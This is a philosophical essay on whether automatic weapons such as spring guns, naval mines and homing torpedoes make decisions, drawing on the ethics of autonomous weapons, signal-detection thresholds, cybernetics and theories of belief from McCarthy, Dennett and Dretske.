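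In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), Tim McFarland argues that the systems that raise legal problems are those programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates. Such programming, he argues, transfers control of these decisions, and responsibility for them, from the people who traditionally made them to those who develop and deploy the system. When McFarland says that a computer "decides", he means only that it starts an action according to its program and not on an operator's command.

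In the spring gun cases, the people who designed the device also set it and wanted the result, so they still made the decision themselves, but on the day they tied the wire instead of the night of the break-in. If the Brineys had bought a ready-made trap, its manufacturer would have made some of the decisions, knowing even less than they did about who might open the door.

Military ethicist Michael Robillard argues that a weapon's apparent decisions are really those of the people behind it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity, and concluded that there may be no suitable person. Robillard replies in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that this argument depends on a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them, which he considers incoherent. In his view,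 the weapon is either a genuine agent, which would bear responsibility and might have rights, or a human institution in physical form.

If an institution is responsible for the harm, Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, assigns that responsibility to its members to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. Harm that no rational agent could have foreseen is an accident, like a rifle unexpectedly blowing up.

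Robillard's choice between two options works well for a spring gun, which nobody takes for an agent, but it is less convincing as a general argument. A guard dog can tell its owner from a stranger and can hold back from biting. Many people would say that it decides whether to bite, but they wouldn't hold it morally responsible. If they are right, something can decide without being responsible, and Robillard has not shown that every machine must fit one of the two options.

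In *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* (The New York Times, 2018), Robillard also imagines a group of people who carry out by hand exactly the same procedure as a weapon's software. He asks whether this would be any less morally troubling, and suggests that the issues are the same. For a spring gun, the group could be one man hired to sit behind the bedroom door and fire when it opens. But he matches the gun only if he fires no matter who comes in. If he would lower the shotgun on seeing a child, he isn't carrying out the same procedure, and he has the discretion that the California judges found missing.

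### The firefighter at the door

If the Brineys' farmhouse had caught fire in July 1967 and a firefighter looking for people trapped inside had opened the bedroom door, the gun would have shot her in the leg. The Supreme Court of Iowa cited a similar case from Virginia, in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

Edward Briney decided on a rule that covered the firefighter, since she opened the door. But he never considered whether to shoot a firefighter, and would presumably have said no if asked. Philosophers would say that he decided *de dicto* that the gun would shoot whoever opened the door, but did not decide *de re*, about this particular woman, that it would shoot her.

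The same gap appears with autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus's *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) notes that programming can restrict a weapon to a category such as enemy tanks, but that it remains hard to predict which tank the weapon will attack, where, and when. His *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes such weapons as executing targeting decisions that their programmers made. The two claims are compatible if the programmers' decision was about the category. Leveringhaus has also argued, much as the California judges did about a pistol in a garage, that removing people from the point where force is used leaves them unable to revise a decision to kill.

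Deciding only about a category is often fine. If a man's will leaves £100 to every grandchild living at his death, it covers a girl born after he signed it, and nobody needs to consider her separately. A crew also doesn't need to consider the exact second at which a depth charge explodes, because nothing about that second would have given them a reason to choose differently. But whether anyone should shoot a person who opens a door depends heavily on facts about that person, which the Brineys' rule left out.

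Somebody should have asked whether to shoot this particular firefighter, and nobody did, so in that sense nobody made the choice. It doesn't follow that the gun made it. If a doctor forgets to check whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the tablet doesn't decide to make the patient ill. The gun also couldn't have settled whether to shoot the firefighter or spare her, since it would have responded in the same way to her, to Katko or to a strong draught. A device would at least need to respond differently to different people before there was any case for saying that it made the choice.

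The gap is more accurately described as a fault in the setter's decision. Edward could have foreseen that people other than thieves might open the door. He could have rigged the wire to an alarm bell, which would have brought somebody to look. Instead he chose to have the gun fire before anyone looked. Leveringhaus argues similarly that people who deploy a weapon knowing that it may do something unforeseen have chosen to impose that risk on whoever is nearby.

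The gap is not always a fault. If the Brineys had wired the doorknob to a camera, it would have photographed the firefighter just as it would have photographed Katko. Nobody would have decided to photograph her in particular, but she would have had little reason to complain. A decision about a kind of event becomes faulty when the stakes are high and the person who set the device could have foreseen cases that called for a different response.

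On most of the six tests, the spring gun does no better than the mine. It has two outputs, firing and not firing. It can distinguish an open door from a closed one, but not a thief from a firefighter. It pursues no goal, and would fire the same way even if the noise attracted more burglars. Only the Brineys weighed anything, when they moved the aim from the stomach to the legs.

Answerability is less straightforward than it was for the mine. Edward told a court that he set the gun because he was "mad and tired of being tormented". That is a poor justification for shooting Katko, but it is about people like him. If the firefighter asked Edward why he had shot her, he could only explain why he had wanted to stop thieves and admit that he had not thought about firefighters.

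## Mines that count and classify ships

A spring gun fires at anyone who opens the door. Many naval mines are more selective, letting some vessels pass and exploding under others, and engineers often call this deciding. Gregory Hartmann, a former technical director of the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, which developed the American navy's mines, writes in *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (1975) that a mine needs "sensors and intelligence to decide what to do" when a target approaches.

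Selective mines are still a danger to shipping. In June, Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) gave estimates of about 80 mines in the strait, mostly of two Iranian types that react to a passing ship without touching it. Iran has not confirmed the number.

### From contact to classification

A contact mine typically floats below the surface on a cable and explodes when a ship hits it. In the classic design, soft metal horns stick out of the casing. When a hull bends a horn, a glass tube inside breaks and releases acid, which activates a battery that fires the charge. Unlike the depth-fused mine, it responds to an object, so it is much less likely to explode in empty water. But it is bad at telling objects apart. In December 1777 the American inventor David Bushnell set kegs of gunpowder adrift on the Delaware River to blow up British warships. The kegs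 missed the warships, and one destroyed a boat whose occupants had handled it carelessly.

Some contact mines are a little more selective. In 1918 the US Navy laid more than 56,000 mines in the North Sea, each with a long copper wire. When a submarine's steel hull touched the wire, the steel, copper and sea water formed a weak battery, and its current set off the mine. A log brushing against the wire would have produced no current, so the mine could distinguish steel from wood.

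An influence mine reacts to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure. Early in the Second World War, Germany laid magnetic mines on the seabed around Britain. After a mine landed, clockwork adjusted the springs on a magnetic needle until it balanced in the local magnetic field, which varies from place to place. A steel ship passing overhead then disturbed the field and moved the needle. The mine adapted to its surroundings, as car navigation does, but it failed the adaptation test because it would have adjusted its needle in the same way whatever its explosion would cause.

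The mine could also respond wrongly without malfunctioning. Hartmann recounts that British tugs towed long electric cables through harbours, and the current imitated a large ship's magnetic field. Navies also fitted ships with coils that cancelled their magnetism, so that a mine would respond to the cable and fail to detect the ship.

American designers later built a mine that reacted to pressure as well as magnetism. Waves alone could set off a pressure detector, so the mine exploded only if both signals arrived together. Neither signal, however strong, could make up for the lack of the other, so the mine was not weighing two pieces of evidence.

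Ship counters, which also date from the Second World War, gave mines a simple memory. Sutton (2026), in *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines*, reports that Iranian influence mines can stay inactive for several days after they are laid and then ignore a set number of vessels. If a crew sets the counter to let two ships pass, the mine will explode only under the third, even if the first produced identical readings. This is the first mine in this series whose behavior depends on its history as well as its current sensor readings.

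The counter is useful because minesweepers often go first. Down To Earth's *How sea mines threaten global trade, and how navies detect them* explains that counting lets a mine ignore smaller vessels and hit more valuable ones. This works only if the valuable ships come later, because the counter records nothing about value. A mine set to let two ships pass will sink a tug that comes third, even if the first ship was an oil tanker. The mine stores only the number the crew chose, not their reason for choosing it. Counting doesn't require a reason or even a brain, since a Venus flytrap counts touches before it closes.

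The American CAPTOR mine (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), in service from 1979 to 2001, classified the vessels it detected. A capsule anchored to the seabed listened for passing vessels and, when it detected an enemy submarine close by, released a torpedo that homed in on the sound. According to *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*, a web page by the association of the US Navy patrol squadron VP-4, the mine had enough computing power to tell submarines from surface ships by their sound. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described it as a 1970s design for use against the fast, deep-diving submarines of the time.

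CAPTOR could respond to a submarine but not to a ship that was just as close and loud. It also had more alternatives than a contact mine. A few years before it entered service, Hartmann described the newest mines as processing information "to a decision - fire, wait, reject". Of the devices discussed so far, a mine that is waiting comes closest to being undecided. It has not yet classified the sound as a target or as something else, and the next few seconds of sound may settle the classification.

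Classifying a sound means determining what is making it, which resembles deciding *that* something is true rather than deciding what to do. Once the CAPTOR mine had classified a sound as an enemy submarine, nothing remained to be decided, because its designers and crew had already decided that it should attack enemy submarines. A sonar operator who makes the same classification may still have to decide whether to attack.

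### Who chooses the threshold

An influence mine needs a threshold, a reading above which it explodes. A ship either hits a contact mine's horn or doesn't, but a magnetic or acoustic reading can take any value, and the sea produces readings even when no ship is nearby. Signal-detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from background noise, describes what setting a threshold involves.

In this invented example, a mine takes one reading an hour. The readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 3 when no ship is nearby, and 25 with a standard deviation of 5 when a ship is overhead. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A threshold of 19 is three standard deviations above the background average, so only about 0.1 per cent of background readings exceed it. The same threshold is 1.2 standard deviations below the average for ships, so the mine misses about 11.5 per cent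 of them. Lowering the threshold to 16 cuts the misses to 3.6 per cent but raises the false alarms to 2.3 per cent.

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 background readings | Misses per 100 ships | Chance of a false explosion within 24 hours if no ship comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | about 1 | 11.5 | 3% |
| 16 | about 23 | 3.6 | 42% |

The last column assumes that the readings are independent. That column matters because a mine can explode only once. Even with the higher threshold, this mine would have about a 62 per cent chance of exploding at nothing within 30 days. A crew that wanted it to last for months would need an even higher threshold, or a second sensor to confirm the first.

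No threshold removes both errors, because the two sets of readings overlap. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If ship readings and background readings were equally common, lowering the threshold slightly from 19 would catch about 26 more ships for each extra false alarm, so 19 is the best setting only if a false alarm is about 26 times as bad as a miss. At 16, the same change would catch about 0.9 more ships for each extra false alarm, so 16 is the best setting only if the two errors are almost equally bad.

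In practice, background readings would be far more common. If they outnumbered ship readings by 100 to 1, a threshold of 19 would be best for someone who considered a false alarm about a quarter as bad as a miss. Statistics can show what a threshold implies, but whoever set it made a value judgement about how bad it is to waste a mine or sink a fishing boat.

Hartmann describes how designers had to make a mine sensitive enough that a ship need not come unnecessarily close, but not so sensitive that it explodes too early. American mines of the Second World War had several sensitivity settings, so the people who prepared them for laying could help decide how sensitive they should be. A modern mine could calculate its own threshold from how serious each of the two errors is, but somebody would have to supply those values.

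### A tripwire and an anti-tank mine

Some writers see an important difference between mines that select targets and mines that don't. In *An Ethical Mine Field*, Sauer (2024) argues that a landmine with a tripwire is only ever off or on. In his view, it selects nothing, so it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. An anti-tank mine whose sensor keeps it from detonating under cars does select targets, which gives it a crude form of autonomy.

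Sauer's example is the PARM, a German mine based on 1980s technology. It stands beside a road and fires a warhead at the side of a passing tank. A thin fibre-optic cable lies across the road, and the mine measures the light travelling through it. A car can safely drive over the cable, but a tank squeezes it hard enough to set off the mine. Tracked vehicles also tend to break the cable, which sets off the mine too. The mine detects only what happens to the cable, not the tank itself, and Sauer warns that a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set it off.

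He then imagines a PARM with artificial intelligence. It keeps the cable but adds a microphone and a heat-sensitive camera. A machine-learning model checks the vehicle's outline, tracks, turret, heat and exhaust. If the intended target is a Russian T-72 tank, the mine fires only at something that weighs as much as a tank and looks, sounds and gives off heat like a T-72. Soldiers can switch it on and off remotely, which they can't do with the existing PARM.

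Sauer thinks the new mine would be better, because its users could foresee more accurately what it would hit and could stop it. He acknowledges that hard questions remain, such as whether a false-alarm rate of one in a million is low enough or should be one in ten million. He also asks whether the mine should disable itself if it loses contact with its users, and whether an enemy could fool its camera and make it fire at a minivan.

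The threshold problem takes a new form when a mine combines several sensors. Suppose that four sensors each wrongly accept one lorry in 20 and wrongly reject one tank in 20, and that their errors are independent. If all four have to agree, the mine will fire at only one lorry in 160,000, but it will miss more than 18 per cent of the tanks. Someone still has to judge whether sparing the lorries is worth missing that many tanks.

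Sauer's distinction between the tripwire and the PARM is less clear than it looks. A tripwire is also selective, since a bird that lands on it may be too light to set it off, while a man who walks into it is not. The PARM also has only two outputs, because it either fires or doesn't. Both devices respond to a physical quantity and have a threshold for firing, so the number of states can't be what separates them.

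The PARM and the tripwire differ in how well their thresholds match a distinction that people care about. The force on the PARM's cable is a fairly good guide to whether a vehicle is a tank, while the pull on a tripwire gives almost no indication of whether the person pulling it is a soldier. This difference is serious under the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it is the one that most concerns Sauer. It supports his claim that the PARM is a more acceptable weapon, but not the claim that the PARM selects and the tripwire doesn't.

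An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, calls even simple mines essentially autonomous because they kill without another person making that decision at the time. It adds that people start the process by choosing the trigger and the place, and that smart mines differ from simple ones in being designed to discriminate. Sauer and the article agree about how a tripwire mine works but disagree about whether it is autonomous, because Sauer's criterion is whether the mine selects its targets, while the article's is whether a person is there to make the choice when it explodes.

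### Target profiles

Richard Moyes's 2019 paper *Target profiles* offers a way to describe all these mines without settling which of them are autonomous. He wrote it for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. For one kind of landmine the profile is any weight above 10 kilograms, and for an anti-vehicle mine it may be any weight above 150 kilograms. A tripwire's profile is a pull of a certain strength, and CAPTOR's was a pattern of sound.

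Moyes contrasts these weapons with ones that people aim at a place and time, such as artillery shells. The depth-fused mine is closer to the shell, because its sensor detects depth rather than a target, and the crew drops the mine where they think a submarine is. People who lay a contact mine or a CAPTOR know what kind of thing will set it off, but not where or when it will strike.

A target profile is always an approximation of what people intended. The mine triggered by 10 kilograms may be meant for enemy soldiers, but most two-year-olds also fit its profile. A narrower profile would spare more unintended targets but also miss more intended ones. The weapon doesn't distinguish between the two, since anything that fits the profile has the same effect on it. For that reason, Article 36 wants commanders to know everything that a profile covers. If a weapon responds to the heat of vehicle engines,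 a commander who uses it against armoured vehicles can't excuse the destruction of civilian cars by saying he didn't know they fitted the profile.

The concept applies both to a spring under a metal plate and to a computer comparing sounds, and it implies nothing about whether either one decides. In both cases it directs attention to the people who chose the profile. That would be harder with a weapon that changed its own profile after soldiers deployed it, because they could not have known what it would come to treat as a target. Article 36 wants the law to prohibit such weapons. None of the mines described here works like that, and even Sauer's imagined PARM uses a model that people trained beforehand.

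### A series without a sharp boundary

If CAPTOR made decisions and a contact mine doesn't, it is hard to say where deciding begins. Engineers could build a thousand mines, each with slightly better sensors than the one before, and no two neighbours would differ enough for anyone to say that one decides and the other merely responds. This can make it seem that there is no real difference between the first mine and the last.

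This does not follow, because noon is very different from midnight even though no single second separates day from night. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because an ancient version involves removing grains of sand from a heap one at a time, with no clear point at which it stops being a heap. They disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Some think there is an exact boundary that nobody can discover, and others think that in the middle cases there is no fact about whether the grains make a heap. On either view, a million grains can make a heap and one grain can't.

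The argument also works equally well in both directions, which is a good reason to distrust it. Suppose the series continues past CAPTOR, one small improvement at a time, to something with all the abilities of a naval officer. The contact mine makes no decisions in the full sense, so if no small improvement can turn a response into a decision, the officer makes none either. But we could also start from the officer, remove one small ability at a time, and "prove" that the contact mine decides. These conclusions contradict each other, so the lack of a sharp boundary can't establish either.

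The gradual series of mines from the contact mine to CAPTOR can't establish that the two differ in whether they decide. Bags of sugar weighing from one gram to a kilogram also form a gradual series, and they all contain the same thing. To show that CAPTOR decided and the contact mine doesn't, one would have to identify something relevant to deciding that only CAPTOR had.

People can draw a sharp boundary where they need one for practical purposes. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, in the text CNAS (2023) published, covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically but excludes mines. The exclusion may be convenient for administrators, but we can learn little about decisions from it. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves*, ask what an autonomous torpedo is if not a "swimming" mine, and CAPTOR was a mine with a torpedo inside it.

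CAPTOR differed from the contact mine mainly in being better at discriminating between vessels. It also had more possible outputs, though it had no knowledge of these alternatives. In the functional sense, CAPTOR made decisions, and did so much more clearly than the contact mine, which does little more than fire or not fire. But improving a device in one respect need not bring it closer to having a different ability, just as making a thermometer more accurate brings it no closer to treating a fever.

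A decision in the full sense requires an open question about what to do, and classifying ships more accurately doesn't create one. Suppose two countries had made peace while one still had a working CAPTOR mine on the seabed. The mine would still have attacked the next submarine that matched its target profile, and making it better at recognizing submarines would only have made it more likely to hit one.

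## A thermostat and a homing torpedo: feedback, goals and beliefs

The torpedo inside a CAPTOR mine steered by the submarine's sound, and each turn changed what it detected next and therefore how it steered. A depth-fused mine can't respond to its own output this way because it explodes only once.

Feedback occurs when a system's output affects its later input. Philosophers have been interested in feedback since the 1940s, because a system that measures its own effects and corrects them seems to be trying to achieve something. If a machine can have a goal, perhaps it can also have beliefs about how to reach it. Something with goals and beliefs sounds much more like a decision-maker than a pressure switch does.

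### How a thermostat corrects itself

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the one somebody has set, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. This is negative feedback, because the output opposes the error that caused it. In positive feedback, the output adds to the signal, as when a microphone picks up its own amplified sound from a nearby loudspeaker, which then howls.

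Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. It switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and in between it leaves the heating as it is. Suppose also that the room cools by 0.5 °C every ten minutes with the heating off and warms by 1 °C every ten minutes with it on.

| Minutes | Temperature (°C) | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | off |
| 10 | 19.5 | off |
| 20 | 19.0 | switches on |
| 30 | 20.0 | on |
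| 40 | 21.0 | switches off |
| 50 | 20.5 | off |
| 60 | 20.0 | off |

The cycle then repeats, with the heating on for 20 minutes in every hour. At 20 °C the heating can be on or off, so the output depends on earlier events as well as the current reading. The same was true of the mines that counted ships.

If someone opens a window and the room loses heat twice as fast, the temperature falls by 1 °C every ten minutes with the heating off and rises by only 0.5 °C every ten minutes with it on. The room takes 40 minutes to warm from 19 °C to 21 °C and 20 minutes to cool back down, so the heating is on for 40 minutes in every hour. The temperature stays between 19 °C and 21 °C, although the thermostat cannot detect windows.

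A timer that ran the heating for 20 minutes in every hour would work as well as the thermostat while the window was shut. If someone opened the window, the room would lose 3 °C in the first hour, and the timer would still run the heating for only 20 minutes in the next. Like the timer, the depth fuse doesn't adjust what it does in response to the results.

The thermostat therefore passes the adaptation test that the mine failed, but only in a limited way. It can adjust how long the heating runs, but it can't correct its designers' assumption that switching something on will warm the room. If an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would switch the cooling on at 19 °C and leave it on as the room got colder.

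*The Engineering of Purpose* traces such devices to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic who lived in Alexandria in the third century BC and needed a steady flow of water for a clock. His solution worked much like a toilet cistern, in which a float sinks with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water then lifts the float until the valve shuts. People say that the valve turns itself off, which is partly true, because the float that shuts it rises only when the valve has been open. But it would be wrong to say that a depth fuse brings itself to 30 metres, because the mine would sink just as fast without one.

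### Purpose in a torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how this work led to a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wiener and Bigelow wrote the essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

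Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to defend the idea of purpose, which many scientists distrusted because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. They proposed to study only an object's inputs and outputs, so that the same terms could describe a cat and a machine. They then divided behaviour into narrower and narrower classes, which amounts to asking four questions in turn.

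| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active, like a cat running | Passive, like a stone someone has thrown |
| Is the behaviour directed at a goal? | Purposeful, like a torpedo that seeks its target | Purposeless, like a roulette wheel or a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback, like the same torpedo | No feedback, like a snake striking at a frog |
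| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat heading off a mouse | Not predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can be aimed at a target or fired at random, and it works the same way in either case. A target-seeking torpedo differs from both because reaching the target is part of how it works.

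A simple homing torpedo might have a microphone on each side. When the sound is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the two sides match. If it turns too far, the sound becomes louder on the right and the torpedo swings back, perhaps further than before. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that such growing swings can make a machine miss its goal. They compare them with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

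In their view, someone who picks up a glass chooses a purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. If so, much of a human action resembles what happens in the torpedo. But unlike the person, who chose to drink, the torpedo did not choose its goal of hunting submarines.

Their scheme is harder to apply to a device that fires once and makes no corrections. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they count a snake's strike as purposeful although it is too fast for the snake to correct. The best way to reconcile these claims is to require only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some point. The torpedo detects the ship throughout its run, but the snake also meets this requirement because it sees the frog before it strikes.

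The depth-fused mine also receives a signal from the rising pressure, but that signal never directs its movement, and nothing is left to steer once the charge goes off. So on this scheme the explosion is active, because the mine supplies the energy, but it isn't purposeful. Like a gun, the mine serves only its crew's purpose.

Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purposeful behaviour seems to include more than they wanted. Someone could argue that the mine meets it, because exploding 30 metres down is a final condition correlated with the surface of the sea. But a clock that strikes twelve when the sun is overhead also reaches a definite correlation with another event, and they deny that clocks are purposeful.

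### Taylor's criticism

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that most of their definitions had this kind of fault. They had defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that by this definition a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. He also complained that they never defined "correlation", and thought it was difficult to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in people's purposes.

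Richard Taylor's criticism appeared in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, which gives the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a human being. They also complained that Taylor had not said what he thought purpose was. Taylor admitted this in his rejoinder, also in that issue, and proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some future state of affairs and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about.

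The example of the car works while the chase lasts, because the man has to dodge in the same way whether a person or a mechanism is steering. But if he runs up a flight of steps, a human driver might get out and follow him on foot, or see his face and realize he is the wrong man. A mechanism built only for steering would do neither. The two therefore differ partly in behaviour, though the difference may not show until something unusual happens.

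The difficulty of identifying goals is more serious. Suppose a ship tows a noisy decoy and the torpedo hits the decoy. The torpedo failed if its goal was to hit the ship, but succeeded if its goal was to hit the source of the loudest sound nearby. The feedback works the same way under both descriptions.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses a similar puzzle about an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes swallows a bit of windblown bark. It might be after flies, or after anything small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in other ways too, but passes up every other chance to eat bark, this is evidence that it wants flies and that the bark was a mistake.

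A torpedo has no other way of pursuing ships, so only what the navy wanted shows that pursuing the decoy was a mistake. Feedback gives the torpedo a state to steer towards, which the mine lacks, but only people can make that state count as hitting a ship.

The torpedo passes the goal test to this extent, but it would do worse than a dog that finds its way round a fence, because a torpedo caught in a net would keep pushing against the net. Its rudder can take many positions, so it has many alternatives. But comparing the sound on its left with the sound on its right does not count as weighing under the test, because a sound on the left is a reason to turn left only for someone who wants to hit its source.

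### Beliefs that help with repairs

If purpose requires belief and desire, a machine can have a purpose only if it can have beliefs and desires. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought even a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguishes between when it is *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is *useful*. It is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

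His thermostat works like the one in the table. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heating is on. He concedes that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he insists on them partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy. But he sees a modest benefit in describing thermostats in terms of beliefs, because the description fits them all even though they measure temperature in different ways.

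A fault in his own house shows the benefit better. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was wrong. The control system had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Asking what each part "believed" was a quick way to list possible causes.

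A technician could talk about the depth-fused mine in the same way. If a weak spring makes it explode at 20 metres, she might say that it thought it was at 30. This seems legitimate by McCarthy's standard, but it is hardly useful, because "the spring is weak" is just as short and also identifies the part to replace.

McCarthy also sketches a test for deliberate action, which bears more directly on whether the mine decides. An output is deliberate if different intentions in the machine would have produced a different output. If the setting on a thermostat's dial counts as its intention, its switching is deliberate, because a higher setting would have kept the heating on for longer. But the mine's explosion would then be deliberate too, because it would have happened deeper if the crew had set the mine deeper. The test works only if we already know which settings are the machine's own intentions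 and which are somebody else's instructions.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that whether a thing has beliefs depends on how its behaviour can be predicted. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to make such predictions. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what its designers built it to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

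He thinks that if this third method reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them. He applies the method to people, clams and chess computers. He also applies it, more modestly, to a thermostat, predicting that it will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

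This looks far too generous. Dennett himself raises the case of the lectern in his lecture room. If we say it believes that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. He answers that this prediction gives us nothing, since we already knew the lectern would stay where it was and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

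The same goes for the mine. If we say that it believes it is at 30 metres and wants to explode there, we can predict an explosion at 30 metres, but anyone who knows how the crew adjusted the spring can predict that already. The description also implies that a mine resting on a ledge at 20 metres would try to get off it, which is false. We could say that the mine wants to explode at 30 metres only if it happens to get there, but then we are adjusting its desires to fit what it does, as with the lectern.

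Dennett argues that people would have beliefs even to an observer who could predict their behaviour from physics alone. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they foresee exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would be missing a real pattern. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but our choice does not determine how well it works.

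It works only slightly for a thermostat, and he explains what would have to change by improving one step by step. The simple thermostat has no idea of heat or of a boiler. Its "belief" that the room is too cold is only a belief that something is too far one way, because the same mechanism could be connected to a water tank or a train and would regulate the water level or the speed. He then gives it an eye to recognize shivering people, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg must be cold in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a building warm, until we can't imagine anything else that its inner states could be about.

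Dennett says that there is "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to a system that really represents the world. He does explain what increases along the way, which is the number and variety of connections between the system and its surroundings. The series of mines from the contact mine to CAPTOR comes with no such explanation. The depth fuse has one input, water pressure, and one output, detonation. With so few connections, the same piston and spring could just as well blow a whistle when the pressure in a boiler got too high.

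Bennett, who agrees with much of this, would exclude the thermostat as well. He thinks talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it unites pieces of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of input always leads to one kind of movement, so we gain nothing by adding that the creature wants food. We do gain something by saying this of an animal that runs, swims, climbs or kills to get food, in response to various sights and smells, because getting food is all that these episodes have in common. This "unity condition" seems a better guide than prediction alone, since it explains why attributing beliefs to the lectern added nothing.

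### Whose reasons are they?

Fred Dretske, whose distinction between triggering and structuring causes helped to separate the sea's part in the mine's explosion from the crew's, thought that none of this addressed the main issue. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an inner state gives a system reasons of its own only if the system's own learning gave that state its role. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because the bend indicates the temperature, but that reason was the engineer's, and it served people who wanted warm rooms.

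Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions. An inner state has to correlate with some feature of the surroundings, and the system has to learn to produce a certain output in that state partly because of this correlation. For example, a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and learns to peck at them selectively. Its visual system already entered a certain state at the sight of red pellets, and this state now causes pecking because of what it indicates. For Dretske, the bird now acts on a belief that there are red pellets in front of it. It also needs a suitable desire, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains, so a bird that isn't hungry may see the pellets and leave them alone.

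The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, does not meet these conditions. It must have some inner state that varies with the season and causes the change, but the plant did not learn to respond to that state.

Butlin reports that Dennett later asked why the role has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. A good answer is that a system that learns depends less on what its makers knew. This is better than answering that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents, which just assumes that they shouldn't. Bennett thinks that either evolution or learning will do, because both can explain why an animal has so many different ways of getting food, and we need such an explanation to expect it to use a new one.

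Suppose that engineers specified in advance every response of the elaborate thermostat that buys fuel and detects when people shiver, so that it never learns a new one. McCarthy would find it useful to ascribe beliefs to it, and Dennett would say that it has them. It also meets the unity condition, because its many responses all keep the building warm at a low cost. But Dretske has to say that it has no reasons of its own for anything it does.

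That is hard to accept if another controller learned the same responses over ten winters. An engineer who opened both might find no difference, yet only the one that learned would be buying fuel for reasons of its own. The imaginary woman who came into existence five minutes ago and opened a window raises the same problem. Dretske could answer that a forged banknote's origin matters even if it is a perfect copy of a real one. But a banknote's origin matters because people have agreed that it should, and there is no such agreement about reasons.

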